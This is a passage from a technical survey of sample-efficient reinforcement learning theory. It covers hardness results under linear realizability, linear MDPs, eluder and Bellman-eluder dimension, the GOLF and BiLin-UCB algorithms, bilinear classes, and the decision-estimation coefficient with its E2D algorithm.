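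Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of the wrong actions don't depend on which action is the secret one. The rewards at the last step reveal it and are large enough to detect, but at H = 50, fewer than one episode in 500 trillion gets that far. The earlier construction instead makes the informative rewards tiny. A generative model removes the obstacle, which gives an exponential separation between online learning and learning with a simulator. In small MDPs, the two kinds of access have nearly the same sample complexity.

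Rare contexts don't fully explain the lower bound either. In a modified version, the secret action leads to a special context from which the agent can reach any other, so each context has a policy that reaches it with certainty. The lower bound still holds because the learner must first find the secret action.

The same work gives two conditions that restore sample efficiency when Q* is linear and has a gap. The first requires that, for every policy, the average squared loss over the contexts it reaches be at most a constant times the square of its average loss. The second limits how heavy-tailed the features can be under any policy, and Gaussian features satisfy it. Both conditions rule out environments where all the difficulty comes from contexts that almost never come up, and in the leaking graph their constants would have to be exponential. The algorithm chooses exploratory actions by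 an experimental design over the current context's features, rather than uniformly, so its bound does not depend on K.

### Few actions

Both constructions need exponentially many actions. That alone can't explain the hardness, since the guarantee of Lattimore and colleagues allows any number of actions, but perhaps a linear Q* is enough when the number of actions, K, is small. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) gives a positive result for a closely related problem, where V*, the best achievable value in each context, is linear. Its algorithm, TensorPlan, uses a simulator and needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/ε)^K.

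TensorPlan resembles OLIVE. It keeps a set of candidate weight vectors, picks the one that predicts the highest initial value, and follows it to check its predictions. In every context, at least one action's reward plus the predicted next value must equal the current prediction. The learner doesn't know which action this is, so the algorithm multiplies the K actions' discrepancies together, and the product is zero whenever any one of them is. Each discrepancy is linear in the weights, so their product is linear in a longer vector that lists all products of K entries of (1, w).

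That longer vector has (d + 1)^K entries, and each failed test adds one independent linear equation. Ignoring noise, at most (d + 1)^K tests can fail, by the same argument that limits OLIVE to M eliminations per step. With ten features, the bound is 121 for two actions and about 26 billion for ten.

The same paper gives a simple example, in a setting with no time limit, where V* is linear but still hard to find. The contexts are the points of a grid whose d coordinates are each −1, 0 or 1, and an action changes one coordinate by one. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent stops at a secret corner. V* is therefore minus the distance to that corner, which is linear in the coordinates because each corner coordinate is −1 or 1. Until the agent reaches the secret corner, every step gives the same reward, so the agent may have to check 2^d corners even though there are only about 2d actions.

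Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, showed that the lower bound for fixed horizons holds with a similar number of actions. Their results and the earlier ones all assume a simulator, and they fit together as follows.

| Linear function | Number of actions | Randomness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | any | none | polynomial |
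| Q* | constant | rewards only | polynomial |
| V* | constant | rewards and transitions | polynomial |
| Q* or V* | at least min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) | rewards only | exponential in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) |
| Q* | exponential in min(d, H) | rewards only | exponential in min(d, H) |

The lower bound in the fourth row is about growth rates. With d = 10,000 and H = 100, the exponent is only proportional to 10, so the theorem is weak at that size, but it rules out any bound polynomial in d, H and K. It also implies that the Bellman rank of a linear class containing Q* must sometimes grow faster than any polynomial in d and H. OLIVE's guarantee is polynomial in K, so if the rank stayed polynomial in these environments, a learner could run OLIVE on the simulator and beat the lower bound.

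Splitting each decision into log₂ K yes-or-no decisions leaves only two actions at a time, but it does not in general avoid the lower bound. The intermediate decisions create new contexts that need their own features, and the bound implies that no general method can supply those features while keeping their number small.

The table has a gap where Q* is linear, K is constant and the transitions are random. TensorPlan's trick doesn't carry over directly, because when the next context is random, the best next action may differ from one outcome to another, in which case no single action makes TensorPlan's discrepancy zero. The 2021 paper left this case open. Assuming that Q* and V* are both linear gives a polynomial bound for any number of actions (the next section covers this model), but only if the assumption holds in all contexts. If it holds only in those the agent can reach, the fourth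 row applies again. When the assumption also covers unreachable contexts, the learner can in effect use it to identify which contexts are reachable.

### Linear conditions that are enough

The most popular sufficient condition is the *linear MDP*, which makes the environment itself linear. The expected reward is ⟨b, φ(x, a)⟩ and the probability of moving to x′ is ⟨ψ(x′), φ(x, a)⟩, where the learner knows the features φ but not b or ψ. For any function f, the Bellman backup is then

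Bf(x, a) = ⟨ b + Σ ψ(x′) · max over a′ of f(x′, a′), φ(x, a) ⟩,

where the sum runs over the next contexts x′. The backup is linear whatever f is, even if f isn't. In the backward method described above, the labels at each step now have an exactly linear average, however poor the estimate from the step after. The fit no longer has a departure from linearity to magnify, so errors add up over the steps instead of multiplying. A linear MDP is also a low-rank MDP whose features the learner knows, and its Bellman rank is at most d.

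Whether an approximately linear MDP can be learned efficiently depends on how the error is measured. Du and colleagues show that if each transition probability only has to be right to within α, their tree is approximately a linear MDP, but the problem stays exponentially hard. Small errors on each of a billion next contexts can add up to more than 1, the total probability. If the errors summed over all next contexts are small, earlier work by Yang and Wang and by Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan gives polynomial bounds.

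A weaker requirement is low *inherent Bellman error*, which is the largest distance from the backup of any function in F to the nearest function in F. When it is zero, F is Bellman-complete. For linear F, this requires only that backups of linear functions be linear. Every linear MDP satisfies it, because the backup of any function there is linear. The backward method needs only this condition, provided it doesn't clip its estimates. In 2020, Zanette and co-authors gave an online guarantee under low inherent Bellman error. Adding a feature can make the condition fail, as with completeness in general.

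The third option is to assume that the action-value function of every policy is linear in the features. Adding features preserves this assumption, and every linear MDP satisfies it. At H = 1 it is the same as assuming that Q* is linear, because policies have no later decisions to differ on. At longer horizons it is far stronger, and it excludes the secret-action environment. Consider a policy that plays a* in just one context deep in that environment and a wrong action everywhere else. Under this policy, a* has a positive value wherever it is available. But apart from the tiny rewards at the last step, a wrong action has value only if it leads to that one context. There are exponentially many such policies, each giving value to different wrong actions, and d features can't represent all of their value functions.

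This assumption comes close to that of a linear MDP. Take two policies that differ only in what they do at one next context x′, and suppose their values there differ by g. One step earlier, their action values at (x, a) differ by g times the probability of moving from (x, a) to x′. Both action-value functions are linear in φ, so their difference is too, and dividing by g shows that the transition probability is linear in φ. The argument fails only at contexts where g is close to zero for every such pair of policies, so the choice of action there hardly matters.

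Lattimore and colleagues had already shown that sample-efficient learning is possible under this assumption with a generative model. Du and colleagues listed the online case as open in 2019, and Weisz, György and Szepesvári settled it in 2023 with a sample-complexity bound polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. Their algorithm learns in which contexts the choice of action barely matters and follows a fixed policy through them. Skipping these contexts leaves a linear MDP, on which the algorithm runs a learner for linear MDPs.

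## 2020 to 2021: eluder dimension, Bellman-eluder dimension and bilinear classes

Linear bandits are easy because the values of about d well-chosen actions determine the values of all the others. The same argument works for any function class in which the values seen so far soon determine the rest, and the *eluder dimension* measures how soon. Like capacity, it depends only on F, so it is the most promising basis for a theory without assumptions about the environment.

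### Eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced the eluder dimension for bandits in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They illustrate it with a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time. The eluder dimension corresponds to the number of new things she can tell them before they can work out her position.

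An input x is *ε-independent* of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if F contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on the earlier inputs, with

√( Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε,

but differ by more than ε at x. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some ε′ of at least ε. In reinforcement learning, an input is a context together with an action.

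For linear functions of two features, the eluder dimension is 2 when no error is tolerated. If such a function is 0.3 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 1), it must be 0.8 at (1, 1), and those two values also determine its value at every other input.

Allowing a tolerance ε makes the sequences longer. One example has a single feature, functions wx with w between −1 and 1, inputs x between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. Two functions differ by at most 2x, so the first input must be above 0.05. Each later input must exceed the square root of the sum of the squares of the earlier ones, so that sum at least doubles every time. The longest sequence has inputs slightly above 0.05, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1, 0.14, 0.2, 0.28, 0.4, 0.57 and 0.8, with these values rounded. An eleventh input would have to be above 1, so the dimension is 10. At ε = 0.01 it is 17. With d features, it is of order d·log(1/ε).

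In the problem with one good arm among K, the eluder dimension is K − 1. Until K − 1 pulls have failed, at least two functions agree on every arm pulled so far but disagree about the next one. For a thousand arms, the eluder dimension is 999, while the VC dimension is 1 and ln N is 6.9. The VC dimension is low because a single successful pull would reveal the whole function, whereas the eluder dimension counts the failed pulls that can come first.

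### What it guarantees for a bandit

Russo and Van Roy analyse an optimistic learner. It fits the observed rewards by least squares and keeps every function whose squared distance from the fit, summed over the arms played so far, is at most some β. It then plays the arm with the highest reward predicted by any of these functions. If the true function is among them, the regret in that round is at most the *width* of the set of kept functions at that arm, which is the gap between their highest and lowest predictions.

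The eluder dimension d_E limits how often the width can exceed a given ε. When it does, two surviving functions differ by more than ε at the new arm, yet their squared differences over all earlier arms sum to at most 4β. Now sort the arms from these rounds into groups, placing each new arm in the first group of which it is ε-independent. A group can hold at most d_E arms. The learner opens a new group only if the arm depends on every existing one, and then the two functions must have a squared difference of more than ε² within each group. There can be fewer than 4β/ε² such groups, so the width exceeds ε in at most

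(4β/ε² + 1) · d_E

rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, β is about 2 ln(N/δ). With a million functions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 13,450 rounds per unit of eluder dimension.

By the same count, the n-th largest width is at most about √(4β·d_E/n). Summing these widths over T rounds gives a regret of order √(d_E · log N · T). The eluder dimension d_E replaces the factor K in the contextual-bandit bound.

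A bound based on the eluder dimension can be much worse than the ordinary bound, which is of order K ln N/ε² for K actions and N functions. Suppose a contextual bandit has a million contexts and two actions, and the i-th of a million functions predicts 1 for the action "right" in context i and 0 everywhere else. The eluder dimension is 999,999, but K ln N/ε² is about 2,800 episodes for ε = 0.1. The eluder dimension allows for the worst possible order of inputs, while here the contexts come from a fixed distribution.

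*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that when functions take only two values, the eluder dimension is finite exactly when the star number and the threshold dimension are both finite. The *star number* is the size of the largest copy of the one-good-arm problem inside the class. The *threshold dimension* is the length of the longest staircase, a set of functions where the i-th is 1 from input i onwards and 0 before it. If m is the larger of these two numbers, the eluder dimension is between m and 4^m. A staircase needn't make a bandit hard, because the last arm has reward 1 under every function in the staircase.

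### Long horizons, and what the assumption does

*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) extended this kind of guarantee to MDPs. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step, like fitted Q-iteration. At each step it fits a function to the labels by least squares and adds a bonus to each prediction, equal to the width of the set of plausible functions at that context and action. The agent acts greedily on these inflated predictions, which draws it towards contexts and actions whose values are still uncertain given the data.

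The bonus depends on the whole dataset and enters the labels for the previous step, which would make those labels complicated and the least-squares fits hard to analyse. The algorithm therefore keeps only a sample of the past data, chosen so that it is likely to include the most informative context-action pairs. Wang and colleagues show that this sample needs only about d_E · log N distinct pairs, up to logarithmic factors.

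Over T episodes, with rewards of up to 1 per step, the regret is at most of order

d_E · √( H³T · log N · log N_X ),

up to logarithmic factors. N_X is the number of context-action pairs it takes to approximate all the others, as judged by the functions in F. For linear functions of d features both logarithms are about d, so the bound is of order d²√(H³T), which is √d worse than bounds designed for linear MDPs.

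The theorem contains no explicit condition on the dynamics. It does require that for *every* function V from contexts to numbers between 0 and H, the backup

r(x, a) + E[ V(x′) ]

lies in F. Bellman completeness demands this only when V comes from a function in F.

The stronger version is in effect a condition on the environment. Let F be the linear functions of d features. If V = 0, the backup is the reward, so the reward must be linear in the features. If V is 1 at a single next context and 0 elsewhere, the backup is the reward plus the probability of moving to that context, so this probability must also be linear. The environment must therefore be a linear MDP. In the 2016 tree, every branch before the last step leads to a different context, so the backup of V can be any function of those branches. F must contain all of these functions, and with K = 2 and H = 20 its eluder dimension is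 over a million.

Realizability can't replace the assumption, because the linear classes of the previous section have an eluder dimension of about d and contain Q*, yet learning with them can still take exponentially many episodes. A low eluder dimension and realizability are enough at H = 1, but at longer horizons the learner also needs a condition that links F to the transitions.

Wang and colleagues need F to contain the backup of every V, not only of each V from F, because their algorithm adds a bonus to its predictions. The inflated predictions generally lie outside F, and the next fit has to represent their backup. An algorithm that is optimistic without bonuses, such as GOLF (below), needs only ordinary completeness.

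### One neuron is too many

Wang and colleagues argue that the backup assumption approximately holds for expressive classes such as deep networks. They use their guarantee to justify practical methods like deep Q-learning, but the eluder dimension of such classes is very large.

The trouble starts with a single neuron, max(⟨w, x⟩ + b, 0), where x is a vector of d numbers. Choose many unit vectors that all point in clearly different directions, and give each one a neuron that is slightly positive at that vector and exactly 0 at all the others. This is the problem with one good arm again, with an arm for every direction. Li and colleagues prove that if the weights have a combined length of at most R, the eluder dimension is at least

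(R/4ε)^(d/2).

With 20 inputs, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 5^20, or about 95 trillion. A linear class of the same size has an eluder dimension of order 20 × ln 100, which is about 92.

Russo and Van Roy bound the eluder dimension of classes g(⟨w, x⟩), where g is an increasing function, by order d·r²·log(1/ε), up to constants that depend on g. Here r is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest slope of g. The neuron has slope 0 on its flat part, so r is infinite and the bound gives no finite limit.

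Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) found the exponential growth independently in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They also showed that a better analysis could not avoid an exponential sample requirement, because every algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε)^(d−2) samples to find an ε-optimal action when a bandit's reward is a single neuron of this kind, even without noise. With d = 20 inputs and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10^18 samples.

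Dong, Yang and Ma also prove that optimism can fail when the problem is easy. If the true reward is linear but the learner uses a class of two-layer networks with d hidden units, an optimistic learner needs exponentially many samples, because some network that fits all the data always predicts a high reward somewhere new. They propose looking for a local maximum of the reward instead. For noiseless rewards, their algorithm finds one using a number of samples that depends on sequential Rademacher complexity, a weaker complexity measure that is polynomial for two-layer networks.

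However, a class can have a low eluder dimension even if representing it with linear functions takes many features. A *parity* function multiplies together a chosen subset of d inputs, each 1 or −1. Parities are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so their eluder dimension is at most d. But Li and colleagues show that writing them as increasing functions of a linear score takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features, which is over a million for 40 inputs. *Bilinear Classes* lists few known classes of small eluder dimension beyond linear functions and monotone transformations of them.

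### Bellman-eluder dimension

By 2020 there were two general approaches to sample efficiency, and neither covered every problem the other did. One bounded the rank of the matrix of average Bellman errors (the Bellman rank), and the other bounded the eluder dimension of the function class F. Jin and colleagues combined them by applying the eluder dimension to the Bellman errors of functions in F instead of to F itself.

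The first change replaces single inputs by distributions. A distribution ν is ε-independent of earlier distributions μ₁, …, μₙ if some function g in the class has

√( Σ (E_μᵢ[g])² ) ≤ ε but |E_ν[g]| > ε.

The second change replaces F by the class of its Bellman errors, the functions f − Bf at a given step. The *Bellman-eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of independent distributions for these errors, maximized over steps. The distributions come from one of two families, and the dimension counts as low if it is low for either one. One family contains the distributions of contexts and actions that the greedy policies of F produce, and the other contains the distributions that put all their weight on a single context and action.

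The first family of distributions gives a low Bellman-eluder dimension when the Bellman rank M is low. The average Bellman error of f under policy π is an inner product ⟨ν(π), ξ(f)⟩ of M-dimensional vectors, so a sequence of independent distributions corresponds to a sequence of nearly independent vectors. Such a sequence has length at most of order 1 + M·log(1 + ζ/ε), where ζ bounds the norms of the vectors.

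If the eluder dimension is low and F is complete, the second family gives a low Bellman-eluder dimension. Completeness means that Bf is in F, so the Bellman error f − Bf is a difference between two functions in F, which is what the definition of ε-independence for inputs uses. Every sequence that is independent for the Bellman errors is therefore independent for F, and the Bellman-eluder dimension is at most the eluder dimension. Without completeness, f − Bf might not be a difference between two functions in F, and this argument would fail.

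Low Bellman-eluder dimension covers more problems than low eluder dimension and low Bellman rank combined. Jin and colleagues construct environments and function classes where the Bellman-eluder dimension is at most 5 while the eluder dimension and the Bellman rank are both arbitrarily large.

### GOLF

Jin and colleagues pair the measure with an algorithm called GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting). GOLF starts with every function in F, keeps a dataset for each step, and repeats three operations.

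1. Among the surviving functions, it picks the one that predicts the highest value at the start.
2. It runs that function's greedy policy for one episode and adds each transition to the dataset for its step.
3. It keeps a function f only if, at every step h, the predictions of f fit their own labels almost as well as possible.

In the last operation, the labels are the reward plus the best value that f predicts at the next context. Let L(g, f) be the sum of squared gaps between the predictions of g at step h and these labels. The test is

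L(f, f) ≤ min over g in F of L(g, f) + β.

Fitted Q-iteration would keep only the g that minimises L, whereas GOLF keeps every f that comes close to the minimum and can therefore choose optimistically among them.

Subtracting the minimum removes the bias in plain squared error. In the two-step environment, let F contain Q* and f₁, the wrong function that had a lower squared error than Q*. This class is complete. On data from going right twice, no function fits the first-step labels of f₁ better than f₁, so its excess at that step is 0. At the second step, Q* fits better than f₁ by 0.0019 per episode. The excess of Q* is 0 at both steps. With enough episodes, the excess of f₁ passes β and GOLF discards f₁.

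The regret bound follows in three steps.

- Q* survives with high probability, so the chosen function f_t always predicts at least the optimal value. The regret is then at most the sum of the average Bellman errors of f_t under its own policy, by the identity that OLIVE's proof uses.
- Each chosen f_t has passed the test on all earlier data. Completeness makes the minimum over g an accurate estimate of the noise, so the squared average Bellman errors of f_t under the *earlier* policies add up to at most a constant times β.
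- The grouping argument for bandits, with distributions in place of arms, turns small errors under earlier policies into small errors under the current one, except in a limited number of episodes.

With d now standing for the Bellman-eluder dimension, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

H · √(d·T·β), with β of order log(N·H·T/δ).

With this regret bound, GOLF finds an ε-optimal policy in about H²·d·log N/ε² episodes. For linear functions, the bound matches the best known one, which comes from an algorithm by Zanette and co-authors that GOLF generalises. For classes of low eluder dimension, GOLF's bound grows with √d_E, whereas the bound of Wang and colleagues grows with d_E. GOLF's bound also needs only ordinary completeness.

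GOLF can take the minimum over g in a second class G instead of F. F then doesn't need to be complete, as long as G contains the backup of every function in F. The bound depends on the capacity of the two classes together.

### Squared error or average error

OLIVE and GOLF are both optimistic algorithms that discard functions violating the Bellman equation. They measure the violation differently, so they need different assumptions.

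OLIVE tests a function by averaging its Bellman error over a batch of episodes, without involving any other function in the class. Q* always passes this test, so OLIVE needs only realizability.

GOLF compares f with the best fit in the class. If the class doesn't contain the backup of some wrong f, the best fit may be no better than f itself, and f then passes the test however many episodes GOLF collects. Q* remains a candidate because it is its own backup, but GOLF could keep choosing f and following f's bad policy. Completeness prevents this by guaranteeing that the class contains the correct answer to every regression.

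In exchange, GOLF uses its data better. The analysis needs the sum of squared average errors over all earlier policies. One episode isn't enough to estimate the square of an average, because squaring a single noisy observation mostly measures the noise. OLIVE therefore runs a large batch of episodes with each policy, and the batch grows with d because the averages have to be accurate to within about ε/(H√d). GOLF runs each policy once, because the noise in its regression is the same for f and for the best-fitting alternative, so it cancels when their losses are subtracted. With the Bellman-eluder dimension d, Jin and colleagues prove a bound of order H³d² log N/ε² for a version of OLIVE that takes no random actions. For d = H = 10, that is 100 times GOLF's bound, ignoring logarithms.

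Squared errors also can't cancel each other, as average Bellman errors can, so GOLF's guarantee holds even when only the second family of distributions, the single context-action pairs, gives a low dimension. OLIVE has no guarantee in that case, so it has none for classes whose only favorable property is a low eluder dimension.

### Q-type and V-type

The definitions so far are Q-type, meaning the roll-in policy chooses the action at step h, while the original Bellman rank is V-type. Either type can give the smaller value, depending on the problem.

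The bandit problem with one good arm shows how the Q-type and V-type ranks differ. In the Q-type matrix, the row for arm j lists the error of every candidate at arm j. Each wrong candidate has an error at its own arm and at the good arm, so the rank is K − 1. In the V-type matrix, each candidate chooses its own arm whatever the row, so all rows are equal and the rank is 1. However, the V-type algorithms take random actions, which adds a factor of K to their sample bound. Both types therefore give a bound roughly proportional to K.

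For a complete linear class, the Q-type rank is at most the number of features d. The backup of f is linear, so the average error is the inner product between a weight vector that depends on f and the average features of the contexts and actions that π reaches. In the V-type version, f chooses the actions, so the average features also depend on f. This breaks the factorisation, and Jin and colleagues note that the rank can be arbitrarily large. Q-type bounds also suit control problems with infinitely many actions, such as the linear quadratic regulator.

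In contrast, POMDPs with reactive functions have V-type rank at most the number of hidden states, but their Q-type rank can be large. In the Q-type version, the roll-in policy chooses the action based on the observation, so knowing the hidden state no longer separates the policy from the candidate function.

GOLF also has a V-type version, which runs H episodes per round, one for each step h, with a random action at that step. The number of rounds is of order H²dK log N/ε². Jin and colleagues prove no regret bound for this version because of the random actions, and they leave open whether the method that Dong, Peng and colleagues used for V-type Bellman rank could give one.

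*Bilinear Classes* lists complete linear classes as a case that Bellman rank does not cover, while Jin and colleagues count them as having low Bellman rank. These statements are consistent because the first is about V-type Bellman rank and the second is about the Q-type.

### Bilinear classes

*Bilinear Classes* appeared at about the same time and generalises Bellman rank in a different way. It keeps the inner product of two vectors but lets the learner measure something other than the Bellman error.

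The learner has a set of *hypotheses*, which can be value functions or models. Each hypothesis f has an action-value function and a greedy policy, and one hypothesis f* has Q* as its action-value function. The learner also has a *discrepancy function* ℓ_f(o, g), which scores hypothesis g on an observed transition o and may depend on the hypothesis f whose policy produced the data. The class is *bilinear* if there are vectors W(g) and X(f) for each step such that:

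- The average Bellman error of f under its own policy is at most |⟨W(f) − W(f*), X(f)⟩| in size.
- For every g, the average of ℓ_f(o, g) on data from f's policy equals ⟨W(g) − W(f*), X(f)⟩ in size.

The first condition ensures that a small inner product implies a good policy, by the same identity as in OLIVE's proof. The second allows the learner to test all hypotheses with one batch of data. The learner needs to know ℓ but not W or X. Bellman rank is the case where ℓ is the Bellman error.

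In a *linear mixture MDP*, the probability of moving from x to x′ under action a is ⟨θ*, φ(x, a, x′)⟩, where φ is known and the weights θ* are not. For example, the environment might mix d known simulators in unknown proportions. The optimal value function can be complicated, and the Bellman error of g doesn't factor, because g's weights and value function change together. The discrepancy function ℓ avoids this by using the same target for every hypothesis g, namely the reward plus *f's* value at the next context. It measures the gap between the average target predicted by g and the observed target. The prediction is linear in g's weights, so the average gap is ⟨θ_g − θ*, X(f)⟩, where X(f) has only d entries.

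Another new example, *low occupancy complexity*, puts the condition entirely on the environment. The probability that a policy reaches a given context-action pair must be an inner product of a vector for the policy and a vector for the pair. The hypothesis class can then be anything, including a class of neural networks, as long as it contains Q* and has finite capacity. The learner doesn't have to know the vectors.

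### When Q* and V* are both linear

The *linear Q\*/V\** model assumes that Q*(x, a) = ⟨w*, φ(x, a)⟩ and V*(x) = ⟨θ*, ψ(x)⟩, where φ and ψ are known features and V*(x) is the best achievable value at x. As the previous section showed, a linear Q* alone isn't enough for sample-efficient learning, so learning in this model also depends on V* being linear.

A hypothesis is a pair of weight vectors (w, θ) for each step. The learner keeps only the pairs that agree with each other, meaning that the largest ⟨w, φ(x, a)⟩ over all actions equals ⟨θ, ψ(x)⟩ at every context x. The Bellman error on a transition is then

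⟨w, φ(x, a)⟩ − r − ⟨θ′, ψ(x′)⟩,

where θ′ belongs to the next step. Subtracting the same expression for the true weights removes the reward on average, and what remains is an inner product between the errors in (w, θ′) and the average features (φ(x, a), −ψ(x′)) under the policy. With 50 features of each kind, these vectors have 100 entries.

When only Q* is linear, the prediction for x′ is the maximum of ⟨w′, φ(x′, a′)⟩ over actions a′. The average of a maximum isn't a function of the average features, so the factorisation fails. A linear V* replaces the maximum with a linear function of the features of x′. This replacement is valid only where the two weight vectors give the same value, so the assumption has to hold at every context, not just those the agent can reach.

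The algorithm for bilinear classes, BiLin-UCB, picks the hypothesis with the highest predicted starting value among those whose average discrepancies on all earlier batches have a small sum of squares. It then collects a new batch with that hypothesis's policy. After about dH rounds, up to logarithmic factors, there must have been one in which X(f) pointed in already explored directions at all steps, and its policy is near-optimal. With vectors of d entries, N hypotheses and rewards of up to 1 per step, the number of episodes is at most of order

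d²H⁷ log N · log(1/δ)/ε²,

up to further logarithmic factors. If the rewards of a whole episode add up to at most 1, H⁷ becomes H⁵. That is looser than GOLF's bound by a factor of dH³, but BiLin-UCB doesn't need completeness. The capacity enters only through a supervised-learning bound on how far averages over a batch can stray from their true values, so any class with such a bound can take the place of N hypotheses. The proof also allows infinitely many features if the data concentrate in few directions.

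### Which measure contains which

Neither of the two 2021 frameworks contains the other. Bilinear classes include factored MDPs and linear mixtures, where a learner with a model class succeeds. The Bellman-eluder dimension must be exponential for some factored MDPs, since OLIVE would otherwise efficiently solve problems that the lower bound for model-free algorithms shows it cannot. However, the Bellman-eluder dimension covers every complete class of low eluder dimension, and these need not have any inner-product structure. The two complexity measures can also differ where both frameworks apply. For complete classes of generalised linear functions, the Bellman-eluder dimension is about d, while Jin and colleagues put the corresponding quantity for bilinear classes at d² or more, up to logarithmic factors.

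Bellman-eluder dimension and bilinear classes both exclude some learnable problems, such as deterministic environments in which only Q* is linear. Coverability, a later measure, is based on data distributions instead.

In the table, "jointly" marks a condition on the environment and the class together.

| Measure | Contains | Assumed of the class | Assumed of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eluder dimension | Linear classes, and generalised linear ones without flat parts | Values seen earlier soon settle later ones; F contains the backup of every bounded function | Nothing explicit, but the backup condition restricts the transitions |
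| Bellman rank | Small MDPs, low-rank MDPs and reactive POMDPs, but not all classes of low eluder dimension | Contains Q* | Jointly, the average Bellman errors form a matrix of low rank |
| Witness rank | Bellman rank, when the learner has a model class | Contains the true model; test functions satisfy Bellman domination | Jointly, a low-rank matrix fits between the Bellman errors and the model misfits |
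| Bellman-eluder dimension | Bellman rank; eluder dimension if F is complete; not witness rank | Contains Q* (OLIVE); is also complete (GOLF) | Jointly, few distributions are independent for the Bellman errors |
| Bilinear classes | Bellman rank; complete linear classes; witness rank after a small extension; not eluder dimension | Contains a hypothesis with the true Q* | Jointly, an inner product of short vectors bounds each hypothesis's Bellman error under its own policy |

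## 2021 to 2026: the decision-estimation coefficient

Low values of Bellman rank, witness rank and the 2021 measures are sufficient for sample-efficient learning, but not necessary. For example, the secret-path family of factored MDPs has a very large Bellman rank but is easy to learn with a model class. In classification, the VC dimension alone determines whether a class is learnable. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar quantity for learners that choose actions in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. Their *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC) gives both upper and lower bounds on regret for any model class. The main difference between the bounds is that only the upper one includes the capacity of the model class.

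### Regret against information

In each of T episodes, the learner picks a policy, then observes the full trajectory and its total reward. The learner has a model class that contains the true environment. A learner with only a value class F also fits this framework, because its model class is the set of all MDPs whose Q* lies in F.

A model m gives each policy π a value V_m(π) and a distribution m(π) over what the learner may observe in an episode. The *squared Hellinger distance* measures how different two such distributions P and Q are:

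D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))²,

where the sum runs over the possible observations o. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no outcome. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time it is 0.0101, close to the square of the difference in probability.

Now fix a reference model m₀, which plays the part of the learner's current guess. Its DEC is

DEC_γ(m₀) = min over p, max over m, of E[ V_m* − V_m(π) − γ·D²(m(π), m₀(π)) ],

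where p is a distribution over policies, π is drawn from p, m ranges over the model class and V_m* is the best value in m. The formula describes a game. The learner commits to p, and an opponent then picks the true model so as to cost the learner as much reward as possible while producing observations that look like those of m₀. The number γ is the exchange rate between regret and evidence. At γ = 100, a model that differs from m₀ by 0.01 per episode has to cost the learner a full unit of reward before the opponent gains anything. The DEC of the class is the largest value over all reference models, and for the upper bound these include mixtures of models in the class.

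In the secret-path family, the marks in the final state depend on the secret path whatever the agent does, so two models with different paths produce different final states under every policy, and D² = 2. If the learner plays the best policy for the reference model m₀, the opponent gets 0 by choosing m₀ and at most 1 − 2γ by choosing any other model, so the DEC is zero once γ reaches ½. With mixtures as reference models, it is zero from about γ = 1.7. Bellman rank doesn't account for the information in the marks because it depends only on errors in predicted value.

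### The K-armed bandit

In a bandit, a policy is an arm and the learner sees only its reward. The lower bound on the DEC reuses the coins of the 2016 proof: every arm is fair in m₀, and model mᵢ raises arm i to ½ + Δ. Whatever p is, the worst of these K models is at least as bad as their average. On average the learner misses the good arm with probability 1 − 1/K and so loses at least Δ/2. It pulls the good arm with probability 1/K, and only then sees any evidence, of size at most 3Δ². So

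DEC_γ ≥ Δ/2 − 3γΔ²/K,

and Δ = K/(12γ) makes the right-hand side K/(48γ).

The matching upper bound comes from a rule called *inverse gap weighting*. Let g be the gap between an arm's reward and the best arm's reward, both as predicted by m₀. The learner plays that arm with probability 1/(λ + 2γg), where λ is chosen between 1 and K so that the probabilities add up to 1. With predicted rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 and γ = 10, the probabilities are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. At γ = 100 they are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

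The learner's loss under any true model m then has three parts.

- It plays arms that m₀ rates below the best. Each contributes g/(λ + 2γg), which is less than 1/(2γ), so together they cost at most (K − 1)/(2γ).
- The best arm of m may be better than m₀ predicts. The learner plays that arm often enough to notice a large discrepancy. Once half of the evidence term is subtracted, this part is at most λ/(2γ), hence at most K/(2γ).
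- The arms it plays may be worse in m than m₀ predicts. The other half of the evidence term limits this part to 1/(2γ).

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) of a K-armed bandit is of order K/γ. If the learner saw the rewards of all the arms after every pull, the DEC would be of order 1/γ.

This proof would also work with the squared difference in mean reward as the evidence, which is never more than D². In general, that isn't enough. Foster, Kakade and colleagues describe a bandit in which the far decimal places of the good arm's reward encode the arm's index. This barely changes the mean reward, but one pull of each arm is now enough to find the good one. The Hellinger distance captures this extra information, which a comparison of means misses.

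### From the coefficient to an algorithm

The algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), repeats three operations.

1. It estimates a model m̂ from all the data so far.
2. It computes the distribution p that attains the minimum in the DEC with m̂ as the reference model.
3. It draws a policy from p, runs it for one episode and adds the result to the data.

The proof takes a few lines. In each episode, add and subtract γ·D² between the true model and m̂. By the definition of the DEC, the regret minus γ·D² is at most DEC_γ(m̂), since the true model is one of the opponent's options. Summing over episodes gives

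regret ≤ T·DEC_γ + γ·(total squared Hellinger error of the estimates).

The first term is the cost of exploration, and the second is the cost of estimation.

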